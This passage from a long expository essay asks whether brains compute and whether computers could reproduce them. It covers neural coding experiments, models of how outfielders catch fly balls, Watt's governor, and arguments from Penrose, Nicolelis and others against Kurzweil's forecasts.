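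A critic can still object that the monkeys had trained on the task for a long time, and that the current may have biased their choices without changing what they saw. Both points limit what the experiments show about perception. But neither explains why the effect nearly always went the way the correspondence predicted, if that correspondence existed only for the experimenters.

### Brain-computer interfaces

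Devices that turn recordings from the brain into text or movement don't prove that neurons carry a code, because the researchers make the key used to decode the recordings. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported on a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. They implanted electrodes in her brain and asked her to try to say sentences that appeared on a screen. A neural network learned to match the recordings to the sentences, then turned her attempts at speech into text at 62 words a minute. The network could learn this because the researchers knew which sentence she was attempting. The key is stored in their software, and her brain doesn't need to contain anything like it, as Brette would expect.

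Monkeys can even learn to use a correspondence that an experimenter has made up. In a 2008 study, Chet Moritz, Steve Perlmutter and Eberhard Fetz at the University of Washington temporarily paralysed monkeys' wrist muscles and connected single cells in the motor cortex to a device that stimulated the muscles according to how fast the cell fired. The monkeys learned to move their wrists again, whether or not the cell's activity had previously been related to wrist movements.

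Some invented correspondences are much harder to learn than others. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler, Aaron Batista and colleagues in Pittsburgh let monkeys move a cursor with the activity of their motor cortex, then changed the rule that turned this activity into cursor movement. The monkeys adapted within hours if the new rule used combinations of activity that the cells already tended to produce, but did much worse if it required new combinations. The experimenters chose the rules, but the monkeys' brains limited which ones they could easily learn, and that limit doesn't depend on how anyone describes the brain.

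Cochlear implants send signals the other way, into the nervous system. Different places along the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, respond to different pitches, and engineers route each band of sound to an electrode near the matching place. Many recipients come to understand speech, but it usually sounds strange at first and takes months of practice. The engineers' mapping gives recipients a usable start, and they learn the rest from hearing people talk. Brette accepts that the idea of a code is useful in cases like this, near the sense organs.

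### What more recordings would add

Kurzweil's 2005 argument relied on the rapid growth of data about the brain. If Brette is right, recording from a thousand times as many cells while an animal looks at known stimuli would mostly give researchers a more complete key for matching neural activity to stimuli. They might then be able to tell from the recordings exactly what the animal was looking at, but still not know what its brain does with that activity.

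Suppose the four direction cells, *U*, *D*, *R* and *L*, respond to moving dots in exactly the same way in two brains. In the first brain, *U* excites a further cell and *D* inhibits it. That cell separates upward from downward motion even in dim light, because *U* still responds more than *D* when the dots move up. In the second brain, no cell compares the two. Researchers cannot tell from recordings of the four cells which brain they are studying. To find out, they would have to trace the connections, record from the cells further along, or change the activity and watch what the animal does. Brette's argument therefore counts against recordings of this sort on their own, but not against the other ways of examining a brain.

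But those methods are slower. Each Stanford experiment required trained monkeys and an electrode placed among cells with a known preference, and it tested a single correspondence. Recording from more cells would have done little to speed them up, so the growth in data that Kurzweil used to set his date is a poor guide to how fast this kind of knowledge grows.

In another commentary, Gauthier and colleagues suggested that researchers first work out what task an animal solves, then build computer models that can solve it, and then look for neural activity that matches the models that best fit the evidence. Brette objects to their claim that neural codes "must" implement such a model, since the animal may solve the task some other way. His objection doesn't apply if researchers treat the models as guesses and use recordings to rule out the ones that don't match. If a recording does match a model,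 researchers still have to change the neural activity to find out whether the animal solves the task that way.

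## Whether behaviour is produced by algorithms

For decades researchers have compared rival models of how baseball fielders catch fly balls. The batter hits the ball high into the outfield, and a fielder up to a hundred metres away has about four seconds to reach where it will land.

Epstein's favourite example is a baseball fielder catching a fly ball. In the information-processing view, as he describes it, the fielder estimates how hard and at what angle the ball left the bat, builds an internal model of its path, and uses the model to guide his legs. Epstein prefers the account in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls* (1995), by McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser. In this account, the fielder just keeps moving so that the ball stays in a constant visual relationship to home plate, where the batter stands, and to the scenery behind it. Epstein calls this "completely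 free of computations, representations and algorithms".

### The older rule

McBeath and his colleagues were trying to replace a rule that the physicist Seville Chapman published in 1968 for balls hit straight at the fielder. *Catching fly balls* (Kistemaker, Faber and Beek, 2009) explains that Chapman showed a fielder can reach the landing spot by cancelling the ball's optical acceleration, meaning any speeding up or slowing down of its apparent rise.

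To see why this works, let *A* be the angle between the horizon and the fielder's line of sight to the ball. The tangent of *A* is the ball's height above his eyes divided by its horizontal distance from him. Suppose the ball starts at eye height with upward speed *v* and horizontal speed *u*, and ignore air resistance. After *t* seconds its height is *vt* − ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. It returns to eye height after *T* = 2*v*/*g* seconds, so its height is also ½*gt*(*T* − *t*).

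If the fielder is standing at the landing point, the ball's horizontal distance from him is the distance it still has to travel, *u*(*T* − *t*). Therefore

tan *A* = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / *u*(*T* − *t*) = *gt* / 2*u*.

The remaining time cancels out, so the tangent rises at a constant rate until the ball arrives. With *u* and *v* both 20 metres per second and *g* = 9.8, it rises by 0.245 every second, and the ball lands about 82 metres away after 4.1 seconds. If the fielder stands still in the wrong place, the tangent does not change at a constant rate.

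| Where the fielder stands | tan *A* after 1 s | after 2 s | after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.735 |
| 10 m too deep | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10 m too shallow | 0.29 | 0.64 | 1.37 |

The rise slows for the fielder who is too deep, from 0.21 in the first second to about 0.11 in the third, so he must run in. It speeds up for the one who is too shallow, so he must go back.

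The fielder doesn't need to know the figure 0.245, because any constant rate will do. If he runs so that the tangent always equals *ct* for some number *c*, his horizontal distance from the ball is its height divided by *ct*, or *g*(*T* − *t*)/2*c*. That distance reaches zero when the ball comes down. The fielder who is 10 metres too deep can do this by running in at a steady 2.45 metres per second, and he will see the tangent rise by about 0.218 a second all the way. He never has to work out the ball's speed, its landing point or the time it has left.

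### The straight-path rule and its evidence

McBeath and colleagues doubted that people could follow Chapman's rule, since people had generally judged accelerations poorly in experiments. The rule also didn't explain why outfielders find a ball hit straight at them harder to catch than one hit to the side. McBeath's team thought that fielders use the angled view they get of the path of a ball hit to the side.

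They proposed that he runs so that the ball's image climbs in a straight line, which they called a linear optical trajectory. Let *B* be the sideways angle between the ball and home plate. The image moves along a straight line as long as tan *A* and tan *B* grow in proportion. For example, if tan *A* is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 while tan *B* is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the ball stays on a line that rises from home plate at about 63° to the horizontal. If tan *A* only reaches 0.5 when tan *B* reaches 0.3, the line to the ball has dropped to 59°. The path is bending towards the ground in front of the fielder, so he has to move further under the ball. People are good at seeing whether a line bends, so this is easier than judging an acceleration.

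The two rules predict different running paths and speeds. For an ideal flight, McBeath's team took the older rule to predict that the fielder runs in a straight line at constant speed, staying level with the ball from side to side. Under the straight-path rule, he should follow a path that curves out slightly beyond the ball, speeding up and then slowing down.

They tested this in two experiments, each with two college students who had some outfield experience. In one, a camera on a tower filmed the students as they ran between 2 and 15 metres to catch balls launched from about 50 metres away. Of the 31 catches, they excluded three in which the ball came straight at the fielder. In the other 28, 71 per cent of the paths curved significantly in the predicted way, and 75 per cent varied in speed as predicted. Only 3 per cent showed the constant speed that the older rule predicted.

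In the other experiment, the fielder carried a camera on his shoulder, so the researchers could see the ball's path roughly as he saw it. They analysed 27 catches. A straight line accounted for a median of 96 per cent of the variation in the ball's optical path, and adding a curve accounted for less than 2 per cent more. But a steady rise also accounted for a median of over 99 per cent of the variation in tan *A*, as Chapman's rule requires. So the experiment supports the straight-path rule but does not rule out Chapman's older one. The sample was also small, and the analysis left out every ball the students missed.

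The study did give a reason to doubt that fielders calculate in advance where the ball will land. If they did, one would expect them to run there and wait, but they usually catch the ball on the run. They also sometimes run into walls while chasing balls they cannot catch. McBeath and his colleagues explain this by saying that a fielder who keeps the image straight knows he will reach the ball but not when.

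Not everyone accepts this description of fielders. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, a study of where fielders look, cites Chodosh and colleagues, who argued that a great outfielder such as Willie Mays looked at the ball, predicted where it would land, ran there at full speed and waited.

### Writing the rule down for a robot

Chapman's rule is easy to turn into instructions. A robot with a camera could do the following:

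1. Ten times a second, measure the ball's angle above the horizon and take its tangent.
2. Subtract the previous tangent to find how much it has risen.
3. Compare this rise with the one before.
4. If the rise is shrinking, speed up forwards or slow down backwards. If it is growing, do the opposite. If it hasn't changed, keep the same speed.
5. If the ball is within reach, catch it. Otherwise return to step 1.

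*Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* similarly states the rule as three conditions: the ball will reach the fielder if its optical acceleration is zero, fly over him if it is positive, and land in front of him if it is negative. An engineer would still have to decide how hard the robot should accelerate and how to allow for the delay between seeing and moving. Kistemaker's team pointed out that earlier studies of human catchers had ignored both factors, and included them in a simulation.

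So the rule can be written as an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. This doesn't refute Epstein, because a fielder might behave as the list describes without going through its steps, but it doesn't support him either. He denies three things, and each needs a separate answer.

Whether the fielder computes depends on the definition. By Piccinini's definition, a mechanism computes if its function is to turn one varying quantity into another by a rule, and turning the ball's optical motion into running speed seems to fit. McBeath and his colleagues used "purely computational" only for the method of working out the ball's parabola, but they also wrote that the fielder "discerns" optical acceleration as curvature. They replaced one account of how he uses information with a simpler one, and someone who holds the information-processing view can accept either.

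Epstein's claim that the rule needs no representations is weaker. At any moment the fielder sees the ball at a single point, which cannot show whether its path is curved. He can detect a curve only if something in him retains the direction the ball was moving a moment earlier. Similarly, a single reading of tan *A* does not show whether it is rising steadily. The trace of the earlier direction may last only a fraction of a second and need not resemble a picture, but it stands for something no longer in view, and it can be wrong.

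He may be right that the fielder runs no algorithm. Instead of going through steps ten times a second, the fielder might follow a continuous law such as

forward acceleration = −*k* × (rate at which the rise of tan *A* is speeding up),

where *k* sets how strongly he reacts. If the rise is slowing down, the quantity in brackets is negative and he accelerates forwards. The law has no first step and no list of instructions, yet from the stands a fielder who follows it would look much like one who follows the list. McBeath's cameras could not have distinguished them.

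### Fielders in virtual reality

Filming ordinary catches cannot settle which rule fielders use, because all the theories predict successful catches and similar running paths, as Fink, Foo and Warren noted in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (2009). At Brown University, they changed a virtual ball's vertical motion in mid-flight so that the theories' predictions would differ. *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (Brown Alumni Magazine, 2010) describes how the players wore headsets and ran freely in a space 40 feet square, while the ball sometimes followed a path that no real ball could take.

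The results matched Chapman's rule but not the straight-path rule or the idea that fielders predict the landing point. In a Brown University (2010) news release, William Warren concluded that fielders "don't have to do a lot of heavy computation in their heads". That claim is much weaker than Epstein's, and it rests on evidence against the rule Epstein praised. McBeath himself later co-wrote a paper (Wang, McBeath and Sugar, 2015) citing evidence that fielders cancel optical acceleration even for pop-ups, balls hit so steeply that their paths can be far from parabolic.

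McLeod, Reed and Dienes noted that Chapman's rule explains how fast a fielder runs but not why he takes one path out of the many that would satisfy it. He also can't tell from the rule whether he can reach the ball, and Postma, Smith and colleagues concluded in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (2017) that people don't judge this by cancelling optical acceleration. In *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, Andrew Wilson and Sabrina Golonka, two psychologists whom Epstein praises, treat the two rules as alternatives that suit different positions on the field, and stress that neither requires the fielder to predict where the ball will be.

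A recent experiment gives prediction more support. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, reasoned that a fielder has to take gravity into account to predict a landing, but not to cancel optical acceleration. In their model, which includes gravity, a fielder who knows the ball's real size can infer its distance from how large it looks. Multiplying that distance by the rate at which the ball first climbs in his view gives its upward speed, and twice the upward speed divided by *g* gives the flight time. In the earlier example, a fielder at the landing point is 81.6 metres from the ball, which at first climbs by 0.245 radians a second. Its upward speed is therefore 20 metres per second, and its flight lasts 4.1 seconds. The model also estimates the landing point, and it updates both estimates as the fielder runs.

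Aguado and López-Moliner tested it on 11 people in virtual reality. They launched balls from 40 metres away that came down 3 metres from where the person had been standing, and set gravity to its normal strength or 10 per cent stronger or weaker. Changing gravity altered the paths people took. In stronger gravity they tended to move away from the ball, as they would if they expected it to stay up longer than it did. A model based on an extended version of Chapman's rule, which also controls sideways movement, predicted that they would move towards it, and extra adjustable parameters did not fix this. The predictive model fitted best if people relied about one-fifth on normal gravity and four-fifths on the gravity they were experiencing.

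The participants ran only a few metres, and the ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight. The experimenters had told them to head for where they thought it would land, which may have encouraged them to predict. With normal gravity, the two models are almost indistinguishable, so the Brown results do not count against the new one. The experiment also doesn't show that people store a value of *g*. Aguado and López-Moliner allow that people might pick up the strength of gravity from the changing image, without representing it internally. But the experiment makes it unsafe to say that research has shown fielders don't predict.

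### When an optimal plan looks like a simple rule

People whose movements fit a simple rule can still be using a complicated model, as Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) found in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*. They simulated a catcher who does everything that Epstein says fielders don't do. He keeps estimates of his own and the ball's position and speed, and he uses a model of how these will change to choose where to run and where to look.

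*Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025) describes a simulated catcher who never knows the true positions. His observations are late and imprecise, and they are less precise for things he isn't looking at directly. After each observation he updates his estimates and how uncertain he is about each. The researchers then calculated how he should run and look to have the best chance of catching the ball, given that running straight to the predicted landing point is risky when the prediction is uncertain.

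When the simulated catcher had time to keep watching the ball, his movements satisfied the four main rules in the literature, including Chapman's rule and the straight-path rule. Yet the simulation didn't measure or represent any of the angles in those rules. He relied more on prediction when his reaction time was long compared with the ball's flight time, or when his observations were poor compared with his ability to predict the ball's path. For a long pass from behind, he was supposed to look back and forth between the ball and the direction he was running.

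So a fielder who fits Chapman's rule could be following that rule or planning with an internal model, and we can't tell which from his running path. This weakens Epstein's argument, which infers from the rule's simplicity that there is no model. But it doesn't show that people do the calculation used in the simulation. Aguado and López-Moliner point out that this calculation starts from positions in space and doesn't explain how a catcher would get them from what he sees.

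### The governor

Epstein's case is weak partly because nobody knows what happens inside a fielder. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder made a stronger case using a machine whose workings anyone can inspect, the centrifugal governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engines. In Tonneau's summary, van Gelder held that the governor has no representations, and suggested that thinking is more like such a system than like a digital computer.

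A steam engine's flywheel speeds up when the steam pressure rises or the machinery it drives needs less power, but factory owners wanted it to turn at a constant speed. *What else could it be?* (2010), a post on the blog that Epstein recommends, describes van Gelder's contrast between two ways to do this. The computational way is a sequence of steps. A device measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how far to move the throttle valve, moves it, and starts again.

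Watt's device has no such sequence. The flywheel turns an upright spindle, from which two hinged arms hang with a heavy ball at the end of each. As the spindle turns faster, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage closes the valve. As it slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens. For a spindle that turns steadily at *ω* radians a second and arms of length *l*, the angle *θ* between each arm and the spindle satisfies

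cos *θ* = *g* / (*lω*²).

Arms half a metre long stand at about 60° when the spindle turns once a second, and at about 66° when it turns 10 per cent faster. This 6° rise closes the valve a little, the engine slows, and the arms sink again.

Van Gelder argued that computing means manipulating representations by rules, and that the arms' angle does not represent the speed. The arms and the engine affect each other at every instant, so the angle doesn't simply follow the speed, and the formula above holds only when both are steady. In his view, the engine keeps its speed without computation, because there are no representations, and without an algorithm, because there are no separate steps. With Robert Port, he described the mind as "a structure of mutually and simultaneously influencing change" that includes the nervous system, the body and the environment. Scientists call a system whose variables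 change together in this way, according to laws, a dynamical system.

In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), the philosopher William Bechtel disputed the claim about representation. He argued that the angle of the arms stands for the engine's speed because the valve uses it that way. The angle passes the test that separated the monkeys' direction cells from heart cells, since lifting the arms by hand would slow the engine. It can also misrepresent the speed. If the belt that drives the spindle slips, the arms sink while the engine is racing, and the valve opens when it should close. The blogger, who had long liked van Gelder's argument, admitted in *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) that Bechtel might have changed her mind about part of it.

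Another reply is that the governor is a dynamical system but could still compute. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, considers van Gelder's followers too hasty and suggests they compare thinking with an analog computer instead. His example is the MONIAC, a machine built in 1949 in which coloured water flowed between tanks to show how money moves through an economy. Its water levels changed continuously and influenced one another, like the arms and the flywheel, but people built it to calculate.

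Neither reply refutes van Gelder's point about steps. Even if the arms represent the speed, no part of the governor first measures, then compares, then adjusts. It is harder to say how much human behaviour works this way. The governor responds only to the engine's current speed, so it is a better model for running after a ball than for planning a game. A fielder can decide tonight to stand deeper tomorrow because of a batter he hasn't seen yet. In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called problems of this kind "representation-hungry", because what guides the behaviour isn't there to respond to.

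### Behaviour as control

Paul Cisek's 1999 argument, which *Brains as Computers* cites, gives a reason to expect governors in the brain. A computer program typically takes an input, processes it and returns an output. Cisek argued that an animal's brain evolved to keep the animal in a good state, which it does by acting on the world and exploiting the reliable ways in which the world responds. An overheated animal, for example, can cool down by sweating or by walking into the shade. On this view, behaviour extends the body's internal regulation into the outside world.

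Cisek's account describes the fielder well. What he sees makes him speed up, which changes what he sees, and the loop continues until he has the ball. A researcher who describes this as input, processing and output has to cut the loop somewhere and treat each moment as a separate problem. But a loop can contain an algorithm, which is in effect Richards and Lillicrap's reply to Cisek. The five-step robot and the catcher in Belousov's simulation are both in a loop with the ball, and the catcher also computes a great deal. Cisek's account therefore changes what we should expect the brain's purpose to be, but leaves open how the brain achieves that purpose.

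### Obeying a law and executing an algorithm

Brette distinguishes models from algorithms, and van Gelder's example depends on this distinction. The laws of planetary motion model how the planets move, but they are not an algorithm, because nobody can break the motion down into a finite set of elementary operations that the solar system performs in order. Brette makes the same point about feedback control systems like the governor, though he allows that some algorithms are feedback systems too.

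A falling stone shows the difference between obeying a law and running an algorithm. By law, after two seconds it has fallen ½ × 9.8 × 2² = 19.6 metres. A program could estimate this by dividing the time into steps and assuming that the stone keeps the speed it had at the start of each one. With steps of one second, it moves the stone 0 metres in the first and 9.8 in the second, for a total of 9.8. With steps of half a second, the total is 14.7, and shorter steps bring it closer to 19.6. The program's answer depends on the size of its steps, but the stone doesn't fall in steps.

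In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane changes during a spike. Computers solve these equations in small steps, but the membrane does not, so Brette doesn't consider it to be running an algorithm. He does count the on-off networks of McCulloch and Pitts as algorithms, because each unit performs one definite operation on the results of others. He argues that anyone who thinks the brain runs algorithms should identify its elementary operations, and he doesn't think anyone has convincingly done so. He grants that people sometimes use "algorithm" loosely for any exact description of what the brain does, but he objects that "not everything lawful in the world is algorithmic".

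Researchers can identify the operations behind some behaviour because each operation produces its own kind of mistake. Some children who are learning to subtract always take the smaller digit in a column from the larger. For 52 − 17, they take 1 from 5 and 2 from 7, and answer 45 instead of 35. Someone who knows that a child has this habit can predict her wrong answers to new problems. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described many such faulty procedures in schoolchildren's arithmetic. Such predictable mistakes are good evidence that the children are following steps, which contradicts Epstein's claim that people never develop algorithms. Brette could accept the example, because his doubts concern thinking other than the arithmetic people learn at school.

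The fielder's mistakes are different. If he reacts too slowly or misjudges how the ball is rising, he ends up a metre or two from it, and a slightly worse judgment leaves him slightly further away. We would expect such errors from a continuous law, but a procedure with many small steps could also produce them. Nobody has shown that he has an algorithm for running to the ball, and he may well not have one.

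### Rebuilding something that has no algorithm

Either way, an engineer can use the result. James Clerk Maxwell analysed governors mathematically in 1868 and worked out when they would keep an engine steady and when they would make its speed swing up and down. A modern engineer could replace Watt's arms with a speed sensor, a chip and a motor that turns the valve. The chip would keep the engine's speed steady by running an algorithm based on a law she had found by studying the original governor, which contains no procedure.

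So even if Epstein is right that the brain has no algorithms, Kurzweil's forecast could survive with a small change to the procedure premise, to allow for laws as well as procedures. Kurzweil would have to give up his more specific claim that the neocortex runs a single algorithm, but he could claim instead that it obeys a single law.

The change makes the separability premise more demanding, because a law like the governor's covers the whole loop. A governor that keeps one engine steady can make another engine's speed swing, because the second engine responds differently. The fielder's rule depends on how quickly he can accelerate and how long he takes to react, and a robot with a different body would need a different value of *k*. To rebuild such an ability, an engineer has to understand the body and its surroundings as well as the brain.

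Researchers may also take a long time to find such laws. Chapman published his rule in 1968, and Aguado and López-Moliner were still producing evidence against it in 2025, even though running to catch a ball is one of the easier human skills to film and measure.

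## Whether a computer could reproduce what a brain does

Meteorologists simulate storms every day, and nobody thinks that a storm is a computer. They divide the air into boxes, give each box a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, and use the laws of physics to calculate the values a few minutes later, repeating this until they have a forecast for the next day. The air doesn't follow this procedure, just as a nerve cell's membrane doesn't solve Hodgkin and Huxley's equations step by step. So even if the brain is not a computer, a computer might still do what a brain does. To refute the forecasts in principle, a critic has to show that a computer couldn't do this.

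Some simulations do the job of the thing they simulate. A simulated adding machine gives correct totals, and a chip that replaces Watt's governor keeps a real engine steady. A simulated storm, however, makes nobody wet, and the philosopher John Searle used examples like this to argue that a simulated mind would not understand anything. Abilities are more like the adding machine and the governor. If a computer simulates a fielder and its output drives a robot's legs, the robot actually catches or misses the ball. Whether the robot feels anything is a separate question.

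The general reason to expect that a computer could simulate a brain is the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine could simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. The ordinary Church–Turing thesis is about procedures that a person can follow, so it could be true even if the physical one is false. Kurzweil's argument from natural law depends on the physical version.

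Nobody has proved the physical thesis, but the known laws of physics fit it well. The exceptions mathematicians have found are strange. In 1981, for example, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave whose starting shape a computer can specify but whose height at one later moment no algorithm can compute. The starting shape is so irregular that nobody expects to find it in nature.

The thesis sets no limit on the memory or time a simulation may need. The standard way to simulate *n* interacting quantum particles exactly, each with two possible states, uses 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Speed matters too, because a simulated fielder must work out each step in time to catch the ball. A critic can therefore accept the thesis and still doubt that anyone could build a computer that does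 what a brain does.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The British mathematician Roger Penrose rejects the thesis. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that mathematicians can see truths that no algorithm could reach. He started from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a consistent formal system of rules strong enough to do arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about numbers.

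Penrose also gave a version based on Turing's halting problem. He numbers all the programs that take a whole number as input, and writes *C*<sub>*q*</sub>(*n*) for program number *q* running on the input *n*. He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that all the methods mathematicians have for showing that a program never stops amount to a single algorithm, *A*. Given *q* and *n*, *A* stops only if it has established that *C*<sub>*q*</sub>(*n*) never stops.

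When *A* is given the same number twice, the computation *A*(*n*, *n*) depends on only one number, so it must be one of the programs on the list, say *C*<sub>*k*</sub>(*n*). When *n* is *k*, *A*(*k*, *k*) is therefore the same computation as *C*<sub>*k*</sub>(*k*). If this computation stopped, *A* would have established that it never stops, which is a contradiction, so it never stops. We have just worked that out, but *A* cannot establish it, because *A* would have to stop to do so. *A* was supposed to contain all our methods, so Penrose concluded that no algorithm contains them all.

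The argument assumes that *A* is sound, meaning that it never stops by mistake, and that the mathematicians know this. Most logicians who have examined the argument reject one or both of these premises. Mathematicians make mistakes. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction. And if a mathematician's brain does run an algorithm, she probably doesn't know which one, so she cannot write down the number *k* or check that the algorithm is sound. Penrose considered this possibility and thought it implausible that mathematicians could rely on an unknowable procedure. A computer can also go through the reasoning above. Although it cannot prove its own soundness, which no mathematician has done either, it can conclude that *C*<sub>*k*</sub>(*k*) never stops if someone gives it *A* and the assumption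 that *A* is sound.

Turing answered an earlier form of the objection in 1950 by pointing out that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect is free of such limits. Richards and Lillicrap make the empirical version of this reply, that nobody has convincingly shown a brain solving an undecidable problem. Someone who could solve the halting problem, which is undecidable, could tell whether any given program eventually stops. One such program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether it ever stops would answer a question that Christian Goldbach raised in 1742 and that mathematicians have still not settled.

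Penrose accepted that if he was right, physics must contain a process that no algorithm can simulate. He looked for it in a future theory of quantum gravity, and he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that it acts in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Nobody has found such a process. If someone did, an ordinary computer could not reproduce it, but engineers might still build a device that uses the same physics.

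### Nicolelis and Cicurel on fields and exact solutions

Miguel Nicolelis, a Brazilian neuroscientist known for connecting monkeys' brains to robot arms, has dismissed Kurzweil's predictions as hot air. He and the Swiss mathematician Ronald Cicurel gave their reasons in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015). They hold that the brain works partly with spikes and partly with continuous electromagnetic fields, which bundles of nerve fibres produce and which affect when neurons fire. The equations for so many interacting parts have no exact solution. A computer has to approximate them with a finite number of digits, and small errors can grow. Nicolelis and Cicurel conclude that no Turing machine can simulate a brain.

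Neuroscientists dispute how much these fields matter, but the conclusion would not follow even if they mattered a great deal. When no formula gives the exact solution to an equation, a computer may still be able to approximate it as closely as anyone needs. For example, no simple general formula describes how three bodies move under gravity, yet engineers calculate the paths of spacecraft between the Earth and the Moon.

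Growing errors limit how far ahead a simulation can predict. After about two weeks, a weather simulation no longer matches the actual weather because it started from slightly wrong measurements, but it still produces storms that form, move and die out as real ones do. Similarly, a simulated brain might soon stop matching the thoughts of the person it was copied from but still be able to do arithmetic, hold a conversation or catch a ball.

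In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can perfectly model or emulate a system as complex as the one behind human thought. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that they had shown only that it is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and that a machine with the same abilities need not re-create the brain. But if current mathematics is inadequate, a forecast of 2029 is still doubtful, because that is very soon to expect better mathematics.

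### Whether an algorithm can find a new use for something

A different argument comes from biology. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, start from what Gibson called affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer to an animal with particular goals. A step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry. Their argument runs as follows:

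1. General intelligence requires finding new affordances, such as new uses for an object.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only deduce consequences from the categories it starts with.

They conclude that no algorithm can have general intelligence, and that some behaviour of organisms is not computable.

Their example is an engine block, which can propel a car, serve as a tractor's chassis, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, weigh down paper or crack coconuts on its corners. Someone who knows that it makes a good paperweight cannot infer from this that it will open a coconut. A program could reach that conclusion if a programmer had told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable, but it would not have discovered anything new.

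The premise about deduction is true of uses, since "cracks coconuts" does not follow from "holds down paper", but both uses follow from the engine block's weight, shape and hardness. A programmer could write a simulation of solid objects that contains their masses, shapes and breaking strengths but no list of uses. A program that simulates dropping coconuts from different heights onto different objects would then find that the corner of an engine block cracks them, even though nobody had programmed in that use.

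Roli and colleagues anticipate something like this with a robot that knocks things about at random. They reply that it cannot identify which of its chance discoveries will matter or, when a solution takes several steps, detect that it is getting closer. Reaching the goal is then "blind luck over some unknown time scale". But a robot can still find the answer by luck over a long time, so their reply shows that the search could be very slow without showing that what the organism does is not computable.

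They also argue that nothing is relevant to an algorithm because it has no wants. Organisms build and repair themselves, so some things are good or bad for them. An AI program, in the critics' view, only turns inputs into outputs, and none of its actions come from the "historicity" of its internal organisation. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a commenter objected that language models have exactly such a history in their weights, because training shaped them, and that the phrase seems to mean memory. This answers the point about history but not the one about goals. Roli and his co-authors hold that a learning program's goals belong to the people who chose what to reward. But an animal did not choose its hunger either, since that came from natural selection.

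The deeper disagreement is about physics. The critics claim that even bacteria can find new opportunities in ways no algorithm can. But if the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, a big enough computer could simulate a bacterium's molecules and everything they do, including things nobody has thought of. Anyone who accepts the critics' conclusion must reject the thesis, as Penrose does, but the critics do not identify a physical process that violates it. They cite the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no single formal model captures everything an organism can do. They compare this limit to Gödel's theorem. The statements about numbers that a formal theory cannot settle rarely matter in practice, they note, so scientists can still model most of what organisms do. They also allow that computers may come to have impressive and quite general abilities. A forecaster can accept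 all of this and still expect such machines, as long as the forecast does not require them to match organisms in every respect.

### Which details to copy

Even if a computer could simulate a brain in principle, somebody would still have to decide which details to include. Simulating every molecule would take far too much computation, but a simulation that leaves out something important will not work.

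It is easy to decide which details of a computer to copy. In 1999 the neuroscientist Anthony Bell described a computer as dualistic, "with its physical set-up designed not to interfere with its logical set-up". If a chip represents a 1 by five volts, it also treats 4.8 volts as a 1. Someone who wants to copy what a laptop does can therefore copy the bits and the instructions and ignore the exact voltages, the temperature of the chip and the atoms in it.

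Bell argued that brains have no line between hardware and software. He thought everything in a brain is "soft", because any part can change and the change can affect the rest. Brette agrees in *Brains as Computers*, because living cells continually rebuild themselves. If they are right, we can't treat the synapses, for example, as the brain's software. A copy of all the synaptic strengths might then leave out much of what matters, and engineers have no specification they could check to find out.

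The fact that nobody designed the brain is a good reason not to assume that any particular level of detail is enough, but it doesn't follow that every detail matters. Nobody designed the atmosphere either, and weather forecasters can ignore its individual molecules. Temperature, pressure, humidity and wind are enough to predict the weather several days ahead, which forecasters know because they compare their predictions with what happens.

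Researchers can test levels of detail in nervous systems the same way. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to measurements from the giant nerve fibre of a squid, taken while they held its voltage at fixed values. The equations have four changing quantities and don't represent individual molecules. Hodgkin and Huxley then used the equations to predict that a spike would travel along the fibre at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. Individual molecules can therefore be left out of a model that only needs to predict the speed of a spike to within about 11 per cent.

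A stricter test is to replace a part and see whether the rest still works. In 2000 Attila Szücs, Allen Selverston and colleagues in San Diego tried this with the small group of nerve cells that drives a rhythm in a lobster's stomach. They built an electronic neuron that reproduced the cells' firing patterns and connected it to living cells whose rhythm was impaired. With suitable connections, the mixed circuit produced the normal rhythm again. The electronic neuron had none of a cell's proteins or genes, so restoring the rhythm did not require copying them.

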